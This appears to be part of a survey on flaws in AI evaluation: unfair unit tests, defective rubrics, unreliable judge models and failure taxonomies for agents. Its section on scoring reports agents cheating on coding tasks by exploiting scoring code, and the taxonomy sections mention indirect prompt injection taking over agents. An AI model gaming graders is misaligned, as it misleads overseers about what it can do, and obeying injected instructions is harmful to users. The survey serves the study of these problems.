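Rubric misalignment, the term R_Q(s) − R_Q(u), is the part of the gap that comes from the grader. A grader can fail a good output or pass a bad one. On a pass-or-fail task, the measured pass rate s differs from the true share of good outputs u by

s − u = b − a

where a is the share of all outputs that are good but fail, and b is the share that are bad but pass. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them good, and the grader fails 10 of the good ones and passes 10 of the bad ones. The score is 50%, which is exactly right, although the grader misjudged a fifth of the answers. To estimate a, someone has to look at outputs that failed, and to estimate b, at outputs that passed.

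### Unit tests that fail correct code

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair tasks that Xu and colleagues used as their main example, has both problems. Each task comes from a bug report that an open-source project has since resolved. The model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and writes a set of changes, called a patch. Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others should pass both before and after the patch, to check that it hasn't broken anything else.

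These tests can fail valid patches because they fit one particular fix. Suppose a bug report asks for a clearer error message, and the developer who fixed the bug also renamed a function. A test that calls the function by its new name will fail every patch that keeps the old one, even though nobody could have guessed the new name from the report.

OpenAI created the 500-task set in 2024 to remove such cases, selecting the tasks from 1,699 in the original SWE-bench after three engineers had reviewed each one. It abandoned the set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. At least 59.4% of the 138,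 or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions.

That percentage doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks. Models tend to fail tasks with unfair tests, so OpenAI was looking where such tests were most likely to be. But even if all the other tasks are sound, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated earlier. If no model could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the leading entries early in 2026 had already reached 79.2%. An honest model could still exceed 83.6%, since a patch can happen to match what an unfair test expects.

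SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes an audit that examined models' attempts, task information and failure records to flag likely faults. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate holds for those tasks, only about 70% of them are sound, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Either some of the faulty tests are too lenient, or models have guessed or remembered details that the task doesn't state. In both cases, adding points to every score would be the wrong way to correct for broken tasks.

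### Passing code that maintainers would turn down

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without help, examined whether the people who maintain a project would accept the patches that pass. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main makes it part of the official code.) Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

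Maintainers are not perfectly consistent and reject some good human work too, so METR included human-written patches in the review as a baseline. Suppose maintainers would merge 70% of the human patches and 35% of a model's passing ones. The model's adjusted share would be 35/70, or 50%. In METR's actual results, after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejected share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

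*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, daily.dev's summary of the study, lists three reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure of the core function. The last two are plain errors that the tests missed, but how much code quality matters depends more on who needs the code. A maintainer will have to read and change it for years, while somebody who needs a script for one afternoon may not care how tidy it is.

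In the same summary, the merge rate is on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Because METR changed the grader but kept the tasks the same, this gap is an estimate of R_P(s) − R_P(u), the loss from the grader on test items. Few studies measure this loss so directly.

The agents METR tested had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer whose patch is rejected reads the comments and tries again. METR therefore claims only that taking the score at face value overestimates how useful the agents are without further help, not that it has found a basic limit on what they can do. The agents date from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and maintainers' opinion of newer agents might have improved faster or more slowly than the test scores. METR found signs that it improves more slowly, but considers that evidence weaker.

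### Defects in written rubrics

Essays, advice and business letters have no unit tests, so evaluators grade them with rubrics. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a rubric can be faulty. Three experts read 85 rubrics from five collections, some written by people and some generated by models, and noted what was wrong with each. GPT-5.2 turned the first round of notes into a draft list, which the experts revised over four rounds, until they found no new defects in additional rubrics.

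The examples in this table are invented. In each one, the task is to write an email of at most 150 words that apologises for a late parcel and gives the new delivery date.

| Defect | What is wrong | Example of a faulty rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A vague term with nothing to anchor it | 10 points if the email is well written |
| Ungrounded | A checkable fact, but nothing to check it against | 5 points if the date is correct; the rubric doesn't give the date |
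| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one item, with no partial credit | 10 points if it apologises, gives the date and keeps to 150 words |
| Missing criteria | A requirement that no item covers | Points for tone and spelling, none for the date |
| Rigid | Stricter than the task | 5 points if it opens with "Dear valued customer" |
| Misaligned | Scores a different goal | 5 points if it promotes express delivery |
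| Redundant | The same thing scored twice | 3 points for an apology, 3 points for saying sorry |
| Hackable | Full marks for padding | 1 point for every polite phrase |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh the main one | 9 points for greeting and sign-off, 1 for the date |
| Low signal | Good and bad answers score alike | 10 points if the email mentions a parcel |

The table has ten rows because it combines the modes from two editions of the list. The April 2026 edition had eight modes. A later edition has nine. It splits "misaligned or rigid" into two modes, adds miscalibrated weighting and drops low signal, so defect rates from different editions are hard to compare, especially for the mode that was split.

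The experts agreed fairly well when they applied the April list, with an average kappa of 0.64. Agreement was lowest for non-atomic (0.54) and highest for low signal (0.86), a mode that later disappeared from the list.

Rubrics with more defects are slightly worse guides to what people prefer. When a judge model using a rubric disagreed with people about which of two answers was better, the rubric had 3.66 defects on average, compared with 3.15 when they agreed. The correlation is 0.16, so the number of defects accounts for less than 3% of the variation in agreement. One serious defect may matter more than several harmless ones, but a simple count weights them equally.

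For the later edition, the researchers introduced one known defect at a time into sound rubrics and tested whether it could be identified. A simple classifier using 17 measurements of the rubric identified the defect correctly in 75.0% of cases, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked directly and 12.5% for guessing. They also examined weighting in rubrics written by experts. In 10 of the 48 they could score, the more necessary criteria tended to carry fewer points. But the necessity ratings came from GPT-5.5 playing the part of several experts, so the finding is a disagreement between human experts and a model, and the humans may have been right.

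### Doctors' rubrics, regraded

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied the eight-mode list to medical benchmarks. Their main one was HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. They used GPT-5.4 to look for defects, then compared it with the majority verdict of five models:

| Defect | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Flagged by most of five models |
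|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid (share of criteria) | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Subjective (share of criteria) | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Non-atomic (share of criteria) | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded (share of criteria) | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| Missing criteria (share of conversations) | 97.7% | 89.1% |

These rates are uncertain because the models disagreed about which rubrics were defective. The share of rubrics that a model called hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9% across the five models. For each defect, the average agreement between pairs of models was low, with kappas of 0.08 to 0.30. The models agreed much more closely when they used the rubrics to grade answers, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88 on whether an answer met a criterion. No physician checked the flags, and a doctor may have had a reason for leaving out something that a model flagged as missing.

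The second half of the study is stronger evidence because it measures how a defect changes scores. Dixit and Hosseini split non-atomic items into parts of equal value without changing the answers or the grader. If an item gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of rest, fluids and a painkiller, an answer that mentions only rest gets 6 points before the split and 2 after it. If the item requires all three, an answer that mentions two goes from 0 points to 4. Splitting should therefore lower scores on "at least one of" items and raise them on "all of" items, whereas a change in the grader's strictness would move both in the same direction.

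As predicted, scores fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points in conversations with a split "at least one of" item, depending on which models answered and graded, and rose by 18.9 points in conversations with a split "all of" item. The effects mostly cancelled out or shrank over the whole benchmark. When Dixit and Hosseini split every such item and compared six models under two common graders, scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points and the ranking stayed the same.

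On MentalHealthBench, another of their benchmarks, splitting "at least one of" items mostly raised scores, by up to 1.8 points. More than half of these items are penalties, compared with only 11% on HealthBench Professional. When a penalty is split, a response loses fewer points for committing just one of the listed faults.

This doesn't prove that the original scores were wrong. A physician who writes "at least one of" may mean that any one of three pieces of advice is enough, in which case the split version is wrong. To decide which version is right, doctors would have to judge the answers themselves.

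### Rubrics written by models

Writing a rubric for every question is expensive, so developers increasingly let a model do it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers from earlier datasets that recorded which answer people preferred. Human annotators wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, usually with four to six yes-or-no checks. Judge models then tried to pick the preferred answer with no rubric, with their own rubric, or with the human one.

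| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised most judges' accuracy by about 27 points, with the best reaching around 85%. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, was more accurate with human rubrics than Gemini-3-Pro was with its own.

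A model-written rubric can reverse a verdict. In one of the questions, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric favours an answer that asks for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total. Similarly, on safety questions, Gemini-3-Flash chose the preferred answer in only 25% to 29% of cases with model-written rubrics, far below chance, and in about 90% with human rubrics, which stated when to refuse.

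Sampling more rubrics per question didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen checks from the human rubric.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. Many of the worse answers are at least 1.5 times as long as the better ones, or more neatly formatted, which explains why some judges without a rubric did worse than chance. On ordinary pairs, all the figures would presumably be higher and the benefit of a human rubric smaller.

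Human-written rubrics can also be flawed. In Qi and colleagues' April sample, experts found 63.2% of the human-written rubrics misaligned or rigid, compared with 20.0% of the generated ones. The generated rubrics were more often vague, with 86.7% subjective, compared with 52.6% of the human-written ones. These findings are compatible with the RubricBench result because RubricBench used unusually careful human rubrics. Two people wrote each one independently, and a senior reviewer kept only what both versions supported. The gain in RubricBench probably comes as much from this care as from human authorship.

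Even with the best combination of judge and human rubric, about 15% of verdicts were wrong. Some of these errors may come from pairs of answers with no clear winner. In other cases, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge identified the decisive fault in an answer but still chose it. For example, one rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste in. The judge wrote that one answer failed to provide it, then chose that answer for its better explanation.

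### Do judge models agree with experts?

Whether a judge model can replace an expert depends partly on how well experts agree with one another. For *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that predict faults in industrial machinery, specialists rated 30 of its scenarios on four-point scales, and Claude Sonnet 4.0 rated the same scenarios with the same instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that works like kappa, was 0.61 between the model and the specialists' consensus. Among the specialists, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, according to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026).

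The model agreed most closely with the specialists' consensus on whether a scenario's official answer was correct, with an alpha of 0.71. Alpha was 0.58 for difficulty, which the model underrated, and 0.55 for realism, which it overrated. These errors are in a constant direction, so they don't average out over many cases. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because a consensus contains less random error than any one specialist's rating.

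Patel and colleagues cite the result to argue that leaderboards may measure the judge as much as the systems it scores. The evidence for this is indirect, since the model was rating the quality of test scenarios rather than agents' answers, and the sample was only 30 scenarios. They also argue, without relying on this result, that if every score on a leaderboard comes from a judge model, nobody can tell whether a change in scores comes from the agents or the judge. Some tasks can be checked independently against a set plan, though an essay can't. The agent benchmark Gaia2 compares an agent's actions with a plan annotated by people. On 450 hand-labelled runs, its automatic checks had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, meaning that nearly all the runs they passed were correct and they passed nearly all the correct runs.

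### False alarms in a school product

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve teachers and pupils, uses judge models to look for faults in its products' answers. When the vendor upgraded one of these judges, the share of answers that passed the check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, though the answers had not become worse. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports this case and discusses false alarms more broadly.

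In six months, the company's judges made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined every flagged case and did not confirm 94% of them. This alone doesn't prove the flags were wrong, because the second model can be mistaken too. But the team also used fixed rules and human review to check 4,002 flags on a set of 2,482 artificial test cases, and considered only 24 (0.6%) of the flags justified.

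Even a good judge can produce a figure this low. If one answer in a thousand has a serious fault, and the judge catches every fault but wrongly flags 1% of the sound answers, a thousand answers will produce one justified flag and about ten false ones. The share of flags that are false grows as real failures become rarer.

The company chose a judge model separately for each kind of fault, rewrote rubrics so that only clear and substantial failures count, and in many cases ran the judge several times, raising an alarm only if every run failed the answer. If a judge wrongly flags a sound answer one time in ten, three independent runs would all flag it one time in a thousand. But a judge that catches a real fault nine times in ten would catch it in all three runs only 73% of the time. Runs of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so false alarms fall by less than this calculation implies.

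After the changes, the judges raised 88 flags on the same test cases, of which 43 (48.9%) were justified. They also caught all 570 examples in a separate set of extreme failures. Rohlfs and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, acknowledge the limits. They tuned the judges on the same 2,482 test cases for which they report results, and they audited the two sets of flags by different methods. The extreme examples also don't measure how many moderate failures the judges now miss, which is the obvious risk of making a judge less likely to raise flags.

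### When cheating counts as success

Evaluators sometimes know what a model did but still have to decide how to score it. An agent can cheat on a programming task by, for instance, exploiting a weakness in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. Scoring such attempts differently can greatly change a model's time horizon, which METR defines as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third scoring method gave 71 hours. METR does not consider these figures robust.

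The rule for scoring cheated attempts can change the measured horizon a lot, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on the longest tasks in the test a model succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts, cheats in 20% and fails in the rest. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate there is 40%, and the horizon is shorter than those tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60%, and the horizon is somewhere beyond the longest task, where there are no data. If the cheated attempts are left out, the rate is 40/80, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly at those tasks.

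Counting a cheated attempt as a failure is right for someone who wants working software, because the attempt is worthless to them. But this scoring may underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available.

### What is the test supposed to measure?

Whether a grader is right depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, and many benchmarks don't define that clearly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks published at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024.

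Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to test, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested, covering ideas such as harmlessness that people understand differently. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

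Even an accurate grader can't fix a weak link of this kind. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A grader can mark every solution correctly, and the total score still won't predict how well a model handles the awkward numbers in a company's accounts.

The reviewers did not always agree about the benchmarks either. Two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their average agreement beyond chance was 0.524. That is only moderate agreement for specialists answering prepared questions about published papers, and it makes the percentages above less certain.

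Their disagreement is an objection to the idea of rubric misalignment, which treats u, the value to users, as a definite number. METR needed a human baseline because maintainers reject some good patches, and the specialists who rated the machinery scenarios agreed well but not completely. Suppose 80% of a model's patches pass the tests, and one maintainer would merge 60% of all its patches and another 40%. The misalignment is then 20 points for the first maintainer and 40 for the second, and the average of 30 is not accurate for either project.

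The objection is valid, so a study of misalignment should report whose judgment it used and how much those people agreed. But the objection is much weaker when the fault is a matter of fact. Maintainers may disagree about whether a patch is tidy enough, but they would all agree that a test is unfair if it requires a function name that the task description doesn't include.

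## How have these failures been classified?

These failures can be divided into overfitting to the test, shift fragility, rubric misalignment and interaction failure. Other researchers' classifications range from four categories to 110, largely because they sort failures by different criteria.

Suppose an airline's chatbot searches the company's help pages before it answers. A passenger writes that her father has died and asks about reduced fares for mourners. In her second message, she mentions that she has already flown. The search returns a page that the airline replaced a year ago, and the chatbot tells her to claim the discount within 90 days. A judge model passes the conversation as polite and complete, but the airline refuses her claim because its current rules require a request before travel.

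This example is invented, but it resembles a real case described in *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026). Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, and a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable.

Someone who sorts failures by visible symptom needs only the transcript and the current rules, and would file the invented conversation under false statements. Sorting it by cause also requires checking the search log, which shows the outdated page, so the conversation belongs under stale data. If the chatbot had made up the same rule without retrieving a page, the same symptom would have had a different cause.

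A third principle is the stage at which the fault enters. In this case it enters during the search, before the model writes anything, so the airline knows which team should deal with it. Finally, failures can be sorted by the repair that removes them. The airline could check every statement about fares against its current rules before sending it. That check would also stop rules that the model makes up, so the two conversations belong in the same group despite their different causes.

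The judge model also failed, because it passed an answer that was useless to the passenger. A scheme that allows only one label per conversation can't record both the false answer and the faulty grading.

### Symptoms in teams of agents

Several later schemes build on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It covers systems in which several language-model agents share a task, for example with one writing code and another testing it. It has 14 failure modes in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains in its own analysis of such systems:

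- **System design issues:** an agent violates the task specification or its assigned role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history, or has no condition for stopping.
- **Inter-agent misalignment:** an agent restarts the conversation, doesn't ask for clarification, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input, or acts against its own reasoning.
- **Task verification:** the agents stop too early, or check the result too little or wrongly.

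Expert annotators identified the 14 modes by reading transcripts from five agent frameworks run on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in a set of more than 200 traces (recorded runs), 42% of failures fell under specification (an earlier name for system design), 37% under inter-agent misalignment and 21% under verification. The dataset has since grown to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, and a language model now assigns the labels, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

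MAST notes when each mode typically occurs, but it sorts mainly by symptom. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), which grades research by how far it interprets its data, places MAST among works that group observed patterns without explaining them. The difference between grouping failures and explaining them matters when someone wants to know why a run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With one model, the agents repeated steps in 59% of successful runs and 71% of failed ones, so repetition is a weak sign of failure. Incorrect verification occurred in 14% of successful runs and 66% of failed ones.

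A single cause can also produce several symptoms. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for agent teams, matches its own list of attacks and faults to the failure modes in MAST. Indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in what an agent reads take over its behaviour, appears under five of these modes, from disobeying the task to ignoring other agents. Task derailment can result from any of four attacks and faults, so counting derailments doesn't show how many attacks occurred.

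The MAST list also depends on the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST modes (lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) don't arise there because they require a shared process, while other failures that do arise have no counterpart in MAST. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three failures in agent teams that estimated probabilities with MAST's modes. Two fit well, but the third, in which the agents converged on a midpoint, fits no single mode.

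Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argue that better models alone won't remove all 14 failure modes, because capable agents can still fail in a badly organised team. They also tried clearer role definitions and better coordination, but these weren't enough either.

### The part of the system at fault

Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts fifteen modes by where in an application they arise, with five in each group:

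- **Reasoning:** false statements, self-contradiction, planning that collapses or loops, overconfidence, and ignored task constraints.
- **Input and context:** ambiguous requests, prompt injection, lost context, unfamiliar subjects, and conflicting instructions.
- **System and operation:** wrong tool calls, failures of the tools themselves, communication breakdowns between agents, violated business rules, and accuracy lost to cost-cutting.

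Vinay drew the failure modes from published research, including MAST, and did not test them on a set of incidents. The point where a failure originates can be uncertain, and the two schemes classify some failures differently. Vinay classifies repeated steps as a reasoning failure, lost history as an input and context failure, and a restarted conversation as an operational failure. In MAST, Cemri and colleagues place repeated steps and lost history under system design, and a restarted conversation under inter-agent misalignment.

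Ambiguous requests raise the same difficulty. Vinay classifies them as an input problem, not a result of the model's behaviour. But an ambiguous request does harm only if the model guesses instead of asking, so this classification leaves out the model's part in the failure. Laban and colleagues found that models often propose a full answer too early.

Bajaj also sorts incidents into six classes by part of the system. An incident is silent if no alert revealed it and people learned of it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review.

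| Class | Examples | Real incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | Unannounced model update, changed user requests | 4 | 50% |
| Infrastructure | Slow responses, exhausted memory | 4 | 0% |
| Integration | Prompt injection, outdated search results | 10 | 40% |
| Evaluation | Contaminated tests, tests unlike real requests | 5 | 100% |
| Safety and compliance | Leaked personal data, invented legal citations | 13 | 62% |
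| Operational | Missing alerts, no plan for a known failure | 0 | no data |

Of the 36 real incidents, 19 (53%) were silent. Bajaj calls the underlying problem evaluation blindness, meaning that a system is failing while every measurement in place looks normal, as with the airline's judge model. The 100% for the evaluation class follows from Bajaj's definition of that class as failures of the measurements themselves. According to the paper's abstract, the operational class is the one that was entirely silent, but this contradicts the paper's tables.

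The classes separate similar-looking failures by cause. The airline's false answer belongs under integration because the search index was out of date. The same answer would count as model drift if it had followed an unannounced change by the model's provider. But Bajaj doesn't apply this principle consistently. Two incidents involving invented legal advice or citations would be model failures if classified by mechanism, but Bajaj labelled them compliance failures because of their consequences.

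The evidence has other weaknesses. Bajaj describes a validation against 50 real-world incidents, but 14 are synthetic composites, including all six operational ones. The real incidents come largely from court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press, so failures that nobody sued over or reported are missing. They also include failures of the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which is not a language model. A second rater agreed with Bajaj's class on all 20 sampled incidents, but the paper cites that rater's own research.

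### Faulty model, faulty labels or faulty measurement?

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictGuide*, sort by cause. ConflictGuide helps coding agents improve machine-learning models by identifying pairs of desirable behaviours that get in each other's way. Its taxonomy has nine root causes and 110 mechanisms. Three of the roots separate explanations for a misleading score:

- The model relies on patterns that held in training but fail under new conditions.
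- The labels it learned from, or the process that produced them, are ambiguous, inconsistent or wrong.
- The metric, benchmark or judge doesn't measure what people want.

In the airline's case, a model trained on conversations from before the rule change might repeat the old rule, which would be a failure under shift. If annotators had marked answers based on the old rule as correct, the failure would come from the labels. Using a judge that scores only politeness is a measurement failure.

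Xu, Zou and colleagues also propose an order in which to suspect causes. Failure under shift is usually a symptom of an earlier problem, such as bad labels, so the search should continue after finding it. If the measurement is faulty, every diagnosis that relied on it becomes provisional. For instance, after OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found unfair tests, o3's failures on those tasks were no longer good evidence about its coding ability.

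The taxonomy does not clearly separate model faults from measurement faults in the case that matters most to a buyer, when a model does well on a test and badly on real requests. Under one mechanism, the fault lies in the model, which fails on new inputs. Under another, it lies in the evaluation, which used inputs unlike those in deployment. The identity's term for shift fragility measures only the size of the loss, so it can be used without deciding where the fault lies.

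The experiments don't show whether the three-way separation works. Xu, Zou and colleagues tested ConflictGuide on five models, none of them a language model, and measured whether its feedback led to better designs. All five conflicts came from two other roots: unsuitable model structure and information lost in compression.

### Can a short list of repairs be enough?

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue that people confuse four things when they count failures:

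1. Failure events are the individual errors that someone observed, such as the conversation about the fare.
2. Empirical categories are labels that researchers choose for groups of events, such as "outdated information".
3. Latent failure modes are the underlying groups that the labels are meant to capture. Nobody can observe these directly.
4. Interventions are repairs, such as the check against current fare rules.

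The number of failure modes in a published list depends on how researchers divide failures into categories. Qi and colleagues changed their list of rubric defects by splitting "misaligned or rigid" into two modes, even though the rubrics themselves stayed the same.

On this basis, Arbuzov and colleagues claim that no finite set of repairs can cover every use of language models, but that a small set may be enough for one deployment.

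The argument for the first claim starts from an endless series of failures, in which any finite set of repairs that covers all the failures before a given one misses that one. If some finite set covered the whole series, it would cover every failure before the tenth and so, by assumption, miss the tenth, which is a contradiction.

The logic is sound, but the assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and the paper calls the result definitional. The result doesn't prove that real use produces such a series. The claim also concerns the worst case. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of failure, with the most common causing half of all errors, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Fixing the ten most common kinds would remove 99.9% of errors, although infinitely many kinds would remain.

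The second claim applies to what Arbuzov and colleagues call a patch, a deployment in which the kinds of request, data formats, users, knowledge sources, acceptance criteria, policies, length of workflow and time period all stay fixed. They look at hard decisions, the few points in an output where a model is prone to err. If repairs target the commonest failure modes first, a sufficient number is

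m ≥ |C|^(1 − ε/e)

Here |C| is the number of failure modes in the patch, e is the error rate at hard decisions before any repair, and ε is the error rate the operator will accept. The formula assumes that the m most common modes account for a share ln m / ln |C| of the errors. Repairing those modes leaves an error rate of e·(1 − ln m / ln |C|). Requiring this to be at most ε and solving for m gives the formula.

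Suppose a deployment has 17 failure modes and gets 10% of hard decisions wrong, and the operator will accept an error rate of 2%. The formula gives 17^0.8, or about 9.6, so ten repairs would be enough. If the operator accepted 5%, five repairs would be enough.

This calculation depends on failures falling into a few large groups that repairs can remove. Arbuzov and colleagues cite strong evidence that the groups are large. In one study of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, two error types accounted for 86% of failures. But the larger of the two, AssertionError (64%), generally means only that a program gave the wrong result on a test, which has many possible causes and no single repair. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite DebugBench, where feedback from running the code helped with syntax errors but not with logic errors. Other repairs help with more than one category.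 Letting a model run Python code, for instance, can prevent mistakes in arithmetic, unit conversion and dates.

The claim also requires the list of modes to stop growing, or nearly stop. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of known modes rises at most logarithmically with the number of failures examined, until it reaches a ceiling. They noted in May 2026 that nobody had published a curve to test this for language models. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has since provided something close, using 3,211 failed runs and 26 detailed labels. On average, a random sample of 50 runs contained 80.8% of the labels, 200 runs 91.9%, 500 runs 95.4% and 2,000 runs 99.2%.

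Under logarithmic growth, every fourfold increase in runs would add the same number of labels. Going from 50 to 200 runs added about 2.9 labels, but going from 500 to 2,000 added only 1.0, so discovery slowed more than logarithmic growth predicts. Part of the slowdown was inevitable, because the curve measures how fast samples recover a fixed set of 26 labels and has to level off at 26. In a proper test, researchers would name the failures afresh in each larger sample, without knowing the final list.

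Deployments also change over time. Providers update models, companies change their rules, and users find new purposes for a product, as OpenAI saw when people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice much more often. Each change can bring failures that existing fixes don't cover.

The 2% error rate applies to one hard decision. If a conversation contains 20 such decisions and the errors are independent, the chance of no errors is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that getting a whole output right is a stricter requirement, which pushes the operator towards covering every known failure mode. They also say that their framework is untested on agents and long exchanges with tools. The argument supports keeping a separate list of failures for each deployment and repairing the most common first, but it doesn't show how short that list will be.

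### The schemes compared

The table below places each scheme's categories under the four failure modes. The placement is approximate because none of the schemes used this division.

| Scheme | Overfitting to the test | Shift fragility | Rubric misalignment | Interaction failure | Fits none of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinay, 15 modes | None | Unfamiliar subjects | None | Lost context, self-contradiction across turns, breakdowns between agents | Failed tools, accuracy lost to cost-cutting |
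| MAST, 14 modes | None | None | Faulty verification, in part | Inter-agent misalignment, lost history | Missing stopping conditions |
| Bajaj, 6 classes | Evaluation: contaminated tests | Model drift: changed requests; evaluation: unrepresentative tests | Evaluation: metrics that no longer track quality | Integration: corrupted conversation state | Silent updates, infrastructure, missing alerts |
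| *ConflictGuide*, 9 roots | Faulty measurement: fitting a benchmark's peculiarities | Model failure under shift | Faulty labels, faulty measurement | No root of its own | Cost, latency, forgetting, privacy |

Neither Vinay's list nor MAST has a category for overfitting to the test, because both classify what happens inside a working system, and overfitting is a property of a score. MAST's verification failures only partly match rubric misalignment, since the faulty checker is usually one of the agents rather than the benchmark's grader. Qi and colleagues' rubric defects would all count as rubric misalignment.

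The failures in the last column matter a great deal in practice. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents ran in endless loops, retried without limit or exhausted their budgets. An agent can solve a task correctly and still cost more than the solution is worth. Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, is a partial exception. If users value a slow answer less and the grader ignores speed, the loss counts as rubric misalignment. That loss doesn't include the operator's costs.

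Silent version changes don't fit because the identity assumes that the tested model is the deployed one. According to Bajaj, developers using GPT-4 through its API noticed in March 2023 that it followed instructions and wrote code differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Reports on developer forums revealed the change after about a week. Vinay's abstract includes version drift among the fifteen modes, but the paper's list omits it, and the paper discusses it only later, as a deployment problem.

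### Short causal lists and long symptom lists

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) groups the failures in 900 traces into four patterns: acting before checking, replacing missing items with plausible ones, being misled by irrelevant data, and breaking down under heavy load. Although this list is short, it mostly describes symptoms rather than causes. In practice, lists of symptoms tend to grow because every new setting produces new ones.

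A long list of failures is useful to the people who run a system because they can apply it to transcripts without running an experiment. Engineers can also use a specific label, such as "ignored another agent's input", to decide where to start reading. Broad categories would hide rare failures. In the 3,211 multi-agent runs, 50 traces were enough to find every broad category, but labels such as sycophancy or a refusal to revise an answer were extremely rare and took far larger samples to find.

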